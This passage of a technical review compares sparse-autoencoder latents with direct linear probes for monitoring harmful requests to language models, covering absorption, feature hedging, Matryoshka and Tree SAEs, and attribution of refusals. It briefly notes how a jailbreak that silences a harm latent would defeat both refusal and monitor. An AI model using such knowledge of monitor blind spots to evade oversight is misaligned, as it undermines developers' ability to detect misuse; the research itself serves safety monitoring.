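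The direct probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. The best single latent did worse. Training the SAE further on chat conversations improved this result considerably, but it was still worse than the direct probe's. Probes on five or more latents were close to perfect on data like the training set, but they lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar data than the direct probe did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

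The researchers noted that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. They had used SAE latents to find that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they removed this and other accidental differences before training either kind of probe. Without that cleaning, the direct probe might have learned these differences.

Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the gap. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the direct probe picks up a mixture of many concepts. Or the concept may exist, but the SAE learned it badly. Lost information was certainly part of the problem, since probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations.

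Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion below the post that this wasn't really a test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise, because a classifier based on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily beat one based on all the available information. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. The reply is more persuasive for building a monitor, because a developer needs a working detector of harmful intent, whatever the reason the latents fall short.

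One task could be unrepresentative, but Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried 113. These ranged from predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page to predicting whether one sentence implies another. The researchers mainly used Gemma 2 9B, and chose the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They asked whether a developer who already picks the best of five standard methods on validation data would get a better final result by adding SAE probes to the options.

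With plenty of balanced data, the developer would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would get slightly worse. SAE probes still brought no average improvement when the training data was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was made rare. In head-to-head comparisons, direct probes also did better when some training labels were wrong and, on eight further test sets, when the test data differed from the training data.

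One of those eight sets shows how a narrow latent can fail. The task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A latent for that phrase had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. It responded more strongly to the phrase in English than in any other language the researchers tried, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The label "mentions of living rooms" was broader than what the latent detected.

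This result does not contradict Anthropic's good result on translated prompts, because the two concern different detectors. The living-room detector used one latent, while Anthropic's classifier could weight many latents from a dictionary with many biology latents. When one latent depends on the language, the classifier can still detect the concept through others, provided that training gave them weight.

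Kantamneni and colleagues also thought that Anthropic's direct probe had been too weak an opponent. Max-pooling makes sense for latents, which each stand for something, but much less for individual activations, which mostly don't. On a random 60 of their data sets, they let direct probes use attention pooling instead, where the probe learns which tokens to concentrate on:

| SAE probe | Direct probe | SAE probe wins |
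|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

The first row covers all the data sets. More than half of the apparent gain from pooling disappeared once direct probes could pool as well. The Anthropic result could still hold, because bioweapons prompts might be among the few tasks where SAE probes do better. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have access to the data.

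The same study also found that dictionary size made relatively little difference to the probes' accuracy across SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents, whereas less sparse SAEs gave better probes. The small effect of size makes sense if training a probe can add the pieces of a split concept back together. A developer with enough labels can therefore worry less about whether the dictionary is too coarse or too fine.

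### Evidence in favour of SAE probes

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. As an interpretability company, Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, but the test was realistic. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. To protect Rakuten users' privacy, Goodfire trained the detectors only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones.

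The SAE probes lost much less recall than direct probes when moved from synthetic to real messages, and they also beat attention-pooled probes. A small language model that Goodfire trained for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when finding at least half of the item was enough. Goodfire also reports an F1 of 96% for its SAE probe, against 51% for prompting the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. That gap is impressive, but it doesn't show whether SAE probes are better than direct ones.

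Goodfire suggests that its SAE's small dictionary may have helped. It had 32,768 latents, or eight per activation dimension, whereas most earlier work used 32 per dimension. A larger dictionary would split concepts more, so a probe with little training data might learn some of the pieces and miss the rest. This is plausible and would be a reason to prefer a smaller dictionary, but Goodfire didn't isolate the effect of size. The messages were also partly in Japanese, which Llama handles less well, and the task was to classify individual tokens. On English-only data, the direct probes did better.

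Max-pooled SAE probes also beat direct probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, an OpenAI study by Tillman and Mossing (2025) that used GPT-4o's activations to detect violence, harassment, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. An even better method, which required more computation per message, was to ask the model whether the passage contained, say, violence, and train a direct probe on the activations that followed the question.

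The ranking of direct probes and SAE probes is still unsettled in 2026. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 data sets of malicious and harmless prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and tested each probe on a data set left out of its training. On Llama 3.1 8B, the direct probe had an AUC of 0.912 and the SAE probe 0.838. On the larger Gemma 3 27B, the SAE probe did better, classifying 76.2% of prompts correctly, compared with 68.3% for the direct probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that explaining such disagreements would require studies that use the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. These results don't meet that condition.

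Newer SAE designs have brought little improvement. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal gains on the 113 data sets used by Kantamneni and colleagues. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with 16,384 known features, most of them arranged as parents and children. Direct probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on this data, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Every feature in the data is a linear direction, as SAEs assume, so the gap can't be due to a language model representing concepts in some other way.

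On balance, a developer who has good labels should start with a direct probe that uses attention pooling, and add an SAE probe if it does better than the direct probe on data from a different source. Even if it doesn't, the SAE may be worth having for finding mistakes in the labels.

### Giving a concept a fixed latent

Labels can also enter earlier, while the dictionary is being trained. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, proposed the guided SAE, or G-SAE, which reserves one latent for each concept that the developer has labelled. The remaining latents are free to represent anything else. For $m$ labelled concepts, the loss is

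$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|^2}{\|x\|^2} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[y_i \log f_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - f_i)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. In the sum, $y_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if not, and $f_i$ is the activity of the latent reserved for that concept, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1.

This should discourage absorption. Suppose a text about biological weapons also carries the label "biology". If the biology latent has an activity of 0.99, its term in the sum is about 0.01. If a child latent activates in its place and the biology latent drops to 0.01, the term rises to about 4.6. In an ordinary SAE, the loss falls when the parent latent stays inactive in such cases.

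Härle and colleagues tested G-SAE on Llama 3 8B with 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 types of private information. For every concept, the most informative latent was the one reserved for it. On average, that latent alone classified 86% of examples correctly, compared with 70% for the best single latent in an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents to match G-SAE's one. They compared detection only with an ordinary SAE, so it isn't clear whether a reserved latent beats a direct probe. The concepts also didn't include a broad hazard together with its subtypes, so the argument about absorption still needs a test.

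Toxicity improved least, from 69% to 78%. Härle and colleagues think it may be too complex for one latent and suggest dividing it into narrower concepts such as hate speech and profanity. So even with labels, someone has to decide how broad the concept should be. Härle and colleagues also acknowledge that labels may be scarce and that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical.

### How labels set the breadth

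Labels remove absorption as a concern for direct probes, but they don't solve the problem of breadth. The labels determine how broad the detector is, and they can make it broader or narrower than the developer intended.

A made-up case shows how. Suppose that every message about biological weapons contains a direction $p$. Three kinds of hazardous request add the directions $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and a history essay adds $h$. All of these have length 1 and are at right angles, and unrelated text contains none of them. The developer has labelled equal numbers of the first two hazardous kinds but has no examples of the third. A simple way to train a direct probe is to subtract the average activations of the harmless examples from those of the harmful ones, and use the result as the weights. If half of the harmless examples are unrelated texts and half are history essays, the weights are

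$$w = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(c_1 + c_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(p + h) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + c_1 + c_2 - h)$$

Each message's score is then $w \cdot x$. Changing only the harmless examples gives these scores:

| Message | Harmless examples all unrelated | Half unrelated, half history | All history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous kinds | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unlabelled hazardous kind | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| History essay | 1 | 0 | −1 |
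| Unrelated text | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the harmless examples are unrelated texts, the probe is a broad detector. It can catch the unlabelled hazardous kind, but only by flagging historians too. If the harmless examples are all history essays, the unlabelled kind scores no higher than unrelated text, because every training example contains $p$ and no probe could learn from them that $p$ matters, whatever the training method. The mixture in the middle column works best here, but a developer who raises the threshold above 0.5 to avoid false alarms will miss the unlabelled kind.

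The harmful examples need the same care. If a broad label covers five kinds of request and one makes up 5% of the examples, that kind has little influence on training, and the probe may detect it less well in exchange for doing better on the others. SAEs similarly tend to learn common concepts over rare ones, but with a probe, a developer who has recorded the kind of each example can give the rare ones more weight. They can also regroup the same examples to train a broad probe and several narrow ones.

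Labels can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from a well-known grammar data set, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably better than a direct probe trained on the faulty labels. Labelling errors don't affect a latent learned without labels, so it can be a useful check.

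#### How few examples are enough

Narrow hazards are rare, so examples may be hard to find. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or of dishonest answers. Using 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty, rather than equally few negatives as positives, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the extra negative examples made almost no difference.

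They also had a language model write extra spam. Adding a modest number of these messages helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the model's writing style. These results suggest that developers with few examples aren't necessarily limited to monitoring broad concepts. However, Tyagi and Heimersheim note that spam is a simple concept, so ten examples may not be enough for "pathogen enhancement steps".

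#### Kinds that nobody labelled

Fomin's experiments give an idea of how well a probe detects a source of danger that is missing from its training data. With ordinary cross-validation, where test prompts come from the same data sets as the training prompts, the direct probe on Llama had an AUC of 0.996. On unseen data sets the AUC fell to an average of 0.912, with large differences between data sets. The probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, when each was absent from training. A developer who had tested the probe only on AdvBench would have greatly overestimated how well it detects requests like those in HarmBench.

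Part of the reason is that probes learn to recognise data sets. Fomin could identify a prompt's data set from SAE latents alone 96.6% of the time. Of the 50 latents with the largest weights in the SAE probe, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma lost at least half their weight or changed sign when one particular data set was left out of training. But removing these latents on Llama barely changed the AUC, so they can't be the whole explanation.

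Detectors may also do poorly on new combinations of familiar subjects. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) uses artificial data in which concepts 1 and 2 appear together in training, as do 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. If the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts, a linear probe can read from the activations anything it could read from the concepts themselves. Under superposition, where concepts outnumber dimensions, this is no longer guaranteed, and linear probes failed on the unseen pair. A probe trained on requests about pathogens and requests about delivery methods might therefore be less reliable on a request that combines the two.

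A dictionary can help find such gaps, because an SAE can learn a latent for a hazard that nobody thought of in advance. A developer could look through the latents that fire on hazardous text, find the kinds of hazard that the labelled set lacks, and collect examples of them. But a kind too rare to have its own latent would probably be missing from the dictionary too.

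## Dictionaries that hold broad and narrow features together

A developer without labelled examples of every hazard still depends partly on a dictionary's own latents, and so must choose its size. A small dictionary has no latents for rare subjects, while a large one splits and absorbs the broad latents. Training and comparing several sizes takes a lot of compute. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposes training all the sizes at once inside a single SAE, so that one dictionary has both broad and narrow latents.

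### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order. The version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents. Its smallest dictionary is the first 2,048 of them, the next is the first 6,144, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full set. Training works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the activity of every latent once and keeps only the strongest.
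2. The decoder rebuilds the activations five times, each time using only the latents in one of the nested dictionaries.
3. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

In symbols, with $M$ the set of dictionary sizes,

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

plus a small term that discourages dead latents. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, and in one of them they have no help from the rest. They lower the loss most by representing whatever is common to many inputs. The last 34,816 latents take part only in the final reconstruction, so they can specialise.

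The four-feature model from the section on absorption shows why this keeps a parent latent active. Take the input $p + c$, where the parent and child directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Let the smallest dictionary contain only the parent latent and the next one contain both:

| Arrangement | Error with the parent latent only | Error with both latents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent fires, child adds $c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
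| Parent is silent, child adds $p + c$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the middle column of errors, where the two arrangements tie, so sparsity favours absorption. The Matryoshka loss also includes the first column, where the error doubles if the parent latent is silent. If training also applies a penalty $\lambda$ on activity at each size, the total is $1 + 3\lambda$ with the parent active and about $2 + 1.41\lambda$ with it silent, so the parent stays active unless $\lambda$ is above roughly 0.63.

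This protection exists only if some dictionary size falls between the parent and the child. If both are among the last 34,816 latents, they enter the loss together, and nothing in the loss discourages absorption. That could easily happen with a hazard such as biological weapons, because early latents go to common features and ordinary text rarely discusses the subject. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random during training, which would sometimes put a boundary between any two latents. On general benchmarks, this did about as well as fixed sizes or slightly worse, but they didn't test whether it protects rare parents better.

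Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could appear only with its parent. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the standard SAE, the parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents stayed active, as the calculation predicts, and the latents' directions closely matched the true features.

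The same contrast appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard dictionary of 300 latents had one latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still fired on both.

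### Results on Gemma 2 2B

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and standard SAEs of the same size. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

This is a large reduction in absorption for a small loss in reconstruction, although training took about 50% longer. However, first letters are a favourable test because they are common enough for an early level to represent, which may not be true of a hazard.

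To test other concepts, Bussmann and colleagues used 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on the single most relevant latent. Matryoshka SAEs beat the standard SAEs at every sparsity level, and beat all six alternative designs when few latents were active. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs stayed level or improved on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. A developer using a Matryoshka SAE therefore has less reason to worry that a larger dictionary will degrade the broad latents.

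Tests on artificial data with known features have given conflicting results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents of five designs on SynthSAEBench, despite reconstructing poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the opposite on the same benchmark. With 100 active latents, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.375 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.825 for an SAE with a fixed number of latents active on every token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test that simpler design, which explains part of the disagreement. But the Matryoshka SAE also scored worse than a design it had outperformed in their test, so the ranking probably depends on training settings or on how researchers measure a match.

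### Feature hedging

Nesting has a drawback, because the smallest dictionary is a very small SAE. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents for a set of correlated features mixes those features together, which they call feature hedging.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for a parent and child. The parent appears alone on a share $a$ of inputs and with its child on a share $b$. If the latent's direction has length 1 and leans from $p$ towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$, the reconstruction error is smallest when

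$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2b}{a}$$

If the child ever appears, the best angle is above zero, so a clean parent latent is never optimal. With $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.05$, the best angle is about 13°, and the latent contains 0.24 units of the child for every unit of the parent. Using this angle instead of zero cuts the average error from 0.050 to 0.038. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on features with these frequencies, the ratio was about a quarter. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because adding some of the child doesn't make the latent fire more often.

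Hedging and absorption have opposite causes. Absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity, and gets worse in larger dictionaries. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and gets worse in smaller ones. It also needs only correlation between features, not a strict hierarchy. (It differs too from the collapse into the parent in *HiPACE*, which depends on a sparsity penalty above a threshold.)

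Hedging mixes other features into the latent a monitor relies on. A biological-weapons latent that includes some of the direction for laboratory procedures would respond weakly to harmless procedures, causing false alarms if the alarm threshold were low. Chanin and colleagues found that when two features rarely appear together, the latent for one subtracts some of the other. If hazardous text rarely used clinical language, a hazardous request in clinical language might therefore score too low.

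Researchers measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing to train it, and checking how far the old latents' directions had moved along the new ones. As a control, they gave the same training to a copy without the extra latents. They tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents and found hedging in all of them, though it was much stronger in those with 4,096 or fewer. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an older latent for a more general kind of link.

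The early levels of a Matryoshka SAE are in the range where hedging is worst. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each level's loss an adjustable weight. When the early levels have a large weight, hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder. When they have a small weight, absorption subtracts some of it. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the two effects almost cancelled out at an early-level weight of 0.25. When the children appeared in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, no single weight worked for all of them, and the best one left slight hedging with the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest. If hazards behave the same way, the remaining misses would be among the rarest kinds.

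On Gemma 2 2B, setting each level's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger level gave better results on probing and splitting than either equal weights or a standard SAE, and absorption stayed low. The paper suggests that a separate weight for each latent might do better still.

### Linking a narrow latent to its parent

A Matryoshka SAE puts broad and narrow latents in one dictionary, but it doesn't record which narrow latents belong under which broad one. Researchers usually call a narrow latent the child of a broad one if the broad one is active on nearly every token where the narrow one is active.

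*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this rule fails. First, a latent that fires very often will seem to be the parent of almost everything. One latent in the paper's dictionary fired on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet many unrelated latents fired only when it did. Second, the rule can mistake weak activity for a parent-child link. A latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", was slightly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so the rule counted a latent for those words as its child.

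They therefore added a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the narrow latent fires, and treat its direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the narrow concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the supposed parent and child, all of length 1, the score is

$$S = \min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right)$$

A high score requires both latents to help represent the narrow concept. The time latent scores well with one of its real subtypes but badly with the political one. This condition isn't enough by itself either, because the probe for a "Monday" latent was closer to a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the broader time latent, although a prefix isn't a kind of time. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions.

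The Tree SAE builds the hierarchy into training. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent, and the SAE sets the latent to zero whenever that parent is inactive. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up reconstruction errors level by level, and this pushes the parent's direction towards its child's concept. Training also moves dead latents to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

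Cao and colleagues tested Tree SAEs mainly on GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active per token. For a sample of 100 broad latents, they counted how many of the supposed broad-narrow pairs had both directions among the five closest to the narrow concept's probe. A considerably higher share of pairs met this condition in Tree SAEs than in standard or Matryoshka SAEs. This is partly to be expected, because the Tree SAE loss was designed to meet it. Tree SAEs were comparable to Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and how well automatic labels fitted, and they reconstructed activations better. But they had more dead latents, and some of their pairs still failed the condition.

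The rule that a child can fire only with its parent has a drawback for monitoring, because when the broad latent misses a message, no latent below it can fire. Suppose the broad latent and the narrow one would each catch 90% of hazardous messages on its own, and their misses are independent. Under the rule, the narrow latent catches only 81%, and a similar latent one level further down catches 73%. Training should make parents fire reliably on familiar text, but relations between latents can change on other kinds of text, as Dorrell's results on French and code showed. A developer could reduce this risk by also recording the child's score before applying the rule.

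An imposed tree may not be meaningful. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE designs on image data, including one with a fixed two-level tree (not Tree SAE). The child features in that tree usually fired with their parents, but they were often more abstract than the parents or had no clear meaning. Most of the other designs also produced only two useful levels. A developer who wants a chain from biology to biological weapons to a particular step may not find all three levels.

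### Keeping the same latents after retraining

A monitor identifies its latents by number, so retraining the dictionary can make its list useless. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the Matryoshka loss rewards general early latents but doesn't guarantee that the same ones will recur in another run or at another sparsity level. Their remedy is a repeated cycle on Gemma 2 2B:

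1. They train a Matryoshka SAE and score each latent in its smallest dictionary. The score multiplies the latent's activity by how sensitive the model's next-token prediction error is to the latent's direction.
2. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, and call it the core.
3. They copy and freeze the core's encoder weights, reset everything else and train again.

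After seven cycles, 197 latents had been in the core for both of the last two cycles. A new SAE given these latents kept using them, while one given 197 random encoder directions almost stopped using those directions. SAEs built on the core also did better on absorption, although their automatic labels fit much worse when very few latents were active. In shorter trials, few latents carried over from one cycle to the next when the sparsity target was 20 to 80 active latents, but many did when it was 160 or 320.

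The method fixes the direction that each core latent detects, but not its firing threshold or decoder direction, so a developer would still have to recalibrate any alarm after retraining. A core chosen for its effect on ordinary text prediction is unlikely to include a latent for a rare hazard. Developers could add the encoder weights of a hazard latent they had already checked, but Martin-Linares and Ling didn't try this.

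### Reading broad and narrow latents together

With both levels in one dictionary, a monitor can record a broad latent and a narrow one for each message. Suppose the broad latent is for biological weapons and the narrow one for a particular kind of request about them:

- **Both fire.** The message is probably of the narrow kind, so the monitor can report the more specific label.
- **Only the narrow latent fires.** Absorption may have silenced the broad latent, or the narrow latent may have raised a false alarm. The narrow concept may also not be a true child of the broad one.
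- **Only the broad latent fires.** The message may be a history essay, a hazardous kind with no latent of its own, or a case that the narrow latent missed. It may also be a false alarm.

How much the middle result is worth depends on absorption. In an invented example, 100,000 messages include 1,000 about biological weapons, of which 100 are of the narrow kind. The narrow latent fires on 80 of those 100 and on 0.1% of all other messages. Where it correctly fires, absorption silences the broad latent half the time in a standard dictionary and 5% of the time in a Matryoshka one, close to the rates for first letters. The broad latent fires on 90% of the other messages about biological weapons and on 1% of unrelated ones. If false alarms are independent, the results are:

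| Latents that fire | Standard: messages flagged | Of the narrow kind | Matryoshka: messages flagged | Of the narrow kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 42 | 40 | 78 | 76 |
| Narrow only | 138 | 40 | 102 | 4 |
| Broad only | 1,816 | 18 | 1,816 | 18 |

In the standard dictionary, a monitor that required both latents to activate would miss half the cases that the narrow latent catches. In the Matryoshka dictionary, the same rule would miss only 4 cases and remove 98 false alarms. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because a novel about a weapons laboratory could easily activate both latents.

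Real latents are also less tidy than this pair. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined 7,067 absorbing latents in the first-letter task and found that none fired only on a subset of its parent's cases. This follows almost from the definition, since an absorbing latent fires where its parent doesn't. In one example, a latent for "st" anywhere in a word took over some cases from a latent for "s" near the start. Adding the "st" latent to the monitor would recover some misses but create new false alarms, because it would also fire on words that don't start with "s". A list of the concept's logical subtypes might not include such a latent.

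A broad latent can fire weakly even when absorption is low. Grandien and colleagues found that, on images, Matryoshka SAEs reduced complete absorption but still had a softer form, in which the broad latent tended to be less active when the narrow one was more active. A high threshold on the broad latent could then cause the clearest cases to be labelled "narrow only" instead of "both". It is safer to record how active each latent is and choose the thresholds together on labelled messages.

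These designs have been tested mostly on spelling, synthetic trees and general benchmarks, and there appears to be no published test of a Matryoshka or Tree SAE on hazardous concepts. The closest study monitors ordinary business topics. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small classifiers to label each token of a response with one of seven topics, such as law, finance or healthcare. They used SAEs for Gemma 3, which Bolik and colleagues describe as Matryoshka SAEs, and took 150 latents from each of ten layers. The classifiers were trained only on text written by another model, but they also worked on text as Gemma generated it. Classifiers on the raw activations had to be several times larger to perform as well. None of the seven topics is a subtopic of another, and Mallagundla and Patel didn't test whether nesting helped.

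## Whether the model itself works at one level

If a dictionary has both broad and narrow latents, the developer still has to decide which ones should trigger an alert. One proposal is to monitor whichever level the model's computation uses. If a model refuses dangerous requests because of a single broad concept of harm, a monitor on that concept would respond to whatever triggers the refusal. The narrower latents might then only record distinctions that don't affect the model's behaviour. If refusal instead depends on separate concepts for drugs, fraud and weapons, a monitor for weapons could use the weapons concept and ignore the rest.

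To find out whether a model works at one level, researchers need tests that measure how latents affect its output. Looking at which latents are active isn't enough, because a latent can be active without affecting the output.

### Attribution, ablation and adding a direction

The tests start from a number that summarises the output, such as the model's score for a word that opens a refusal, minus its average score for other words. Ablation sets one latent to zero and measures how far this number falls. Repeating that for every active latent is slow, so researchers often estimate the result with attribution. Let $g$ be the gradient, which gives how fast the number changes as the activations move in each direction. The attribution of latent $i$ is

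$$A_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

Ablating the latent (setting it to zero) removes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activations, so $A_i$ is the drop that ablation would cause if the model responded linearly. A single backward pass gives $g$, and therefore the attribution of every latent. The third test adds a latent's direction to the activations on other text and checks whether the output changes.

These tests can disagree. Suppose a model's refusal score is $a + b$, capped at 1, where $a$ is the activation of a general harm latent and $b$ is that of a drug latent, and both are 1 on some request. Ablating either latent leaves the score at 1. Attribution also assigns zero to both, because a small change in either doesn't affect the score. But adding either latent's direction to a harmless request raises the score from 0 to 1, and ablating both latents on the original request lowers it to 0.

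A latent can matter even if removing it changes nothing. If adding a direction changes the output, that direction is enough to cause the change, but the model may not use it when processing ordinary text. A large addition can also produce activations that no real text would.

### The harm latent behind a refusal

The best-known evidence that a model works at a broad level comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues studied its refusal to help synthesise a drug. The latent with the strongest attribution for the refusal was the general harm latent from the introduction, which covers far more than drugs. This suggests that the refusal relied on a broad concept of harm rather than a specific concept of drug-making.

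That is plausible, since safety training teaches a model to give much the same reply to many kinds of dangerous request, so it has little need to distinguish the reasons when choosing that reply. However, the result covers only one request and one kind of output. If the model had answered, it would have needed to represent which drug the user meant, and attribution for a word in the answer would probably have ranked narrower latents higher. A model could easily use a broad concept when deciding whether to help and narrower ones when writing the answer.

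A hazard monitor is most useful when the model fails to refuse. If a jailbreak works by preventing the general harm latent from firing, a monitor on that latent will fail in the same conversations as the refusal. Otherwise, the latent may still fire, and the monitor would catch the jailbreak. A developer can't tell these cases apart using attribution on a successful refusal, so they would have to test the latent on jailbreaks that succeeded.

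Attribution also depends on the dictionary. Take the parent direction $p$ and child direction $c$ from the section on absorption, and suppose that the model's refusal uses only the parent, so $g = p$. On the input $p + c$, the attributions are:

| Dictionary | Parent's activity | Parent's attribution | Child's activity | Child's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
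| With full absorption | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The model is the same in both rows, but absorption shifts all the attribution to the narrow latent. This happened with the latent for "short" in the first-letter experiments.

Absorption can't explain the result in Claude, because it would have reduced the attribution to the general harm latent. A missing latent might explain it, since a concept can only receive attribution if it has a latent, and rare concepts often have none. If the refusal partly depended on a narrow concept without a latent, that part of the effect would be attributed to the reconstruction error or to latents that happened to point in a similar direction.

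### Parent and child directions with the same effect

A more direct test is to push the model along a broad direction and a narrow one and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues, who derived the threshold for collapse into the parent, did this at layer 6 of Pythia-160m. They measured the model's score for the correct parent category, such as "fruit", relative to alternatives. These are the median changes:

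| Intervention | Change in the parent category's score |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child direction | +0.0523 |
| Subtract the parent direction | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add a random direction at right angles | −0.0009 |
| Ablate the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The random directions did almost nothing, and reversing the sign reversed the effect, so the result isn't a side effect of disturbing the model. But the parent and child directions worked equally well, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the family as a whole, not to a unique parent latent.

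Their own model of a family suggests why. A child direction there is $v + \alpha r$, the parent's direction plus whatever sets the child apart. Scaled to length 1, it has a similarity to the parent of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

which is about 0.95 when $\alpha^2$ is 0.1. If the output depended only on $v$, adding such a child would have 95% of the parent's effect. A near tie is therefore what one would expect from similar children even if the model used only the broad concept. It is also what one would expect if the model used each child separately and every child raised the score for "fruit".

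Researchers could separate these possibilities by removing the parent's part from the child direction and adding only what remains. If that changed the score for "apple" but not for "fruit", the model would be using the two levels for different outputs. Zhang and colleagues recommend a test like this as a next step. They acknowledge that they have shown only that the directions are sufficient to change the score. Ablating the parent direction lowered the score only about a sixth as much as adding it raised the score, so there is much less evidence that the model needs that direction.

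The tie is still useful for designing a monitor. If several related latents push the model's output the same way, there is little reason to trust the best-labeled one over the others, and a developer could test their combined activity as well as each one alone. But the evidence comes from noun families, such as fruit, in a very small model, and may not hold for hazardous subjects.

### What counts as one unit

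Perhaps the right level is the one at which latents become basic units that need no further division. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tried to define such units precisely. They ask that a dictionary meet five criteria:

- **Non-redundancy:** no two latents stand for the same concept.
- **Completeness:** every concept has a latent.
- **Monosemanticity:** each latent stands for only one concept.
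- **No dead units:** every latent gets used.
- **Sparsity:** only a few latents are active on any one input.

The first four describe a one-to-one match between latents and concepts. The fifth is there because people can't use an explanation with a thousand parts, even if each part is clear.

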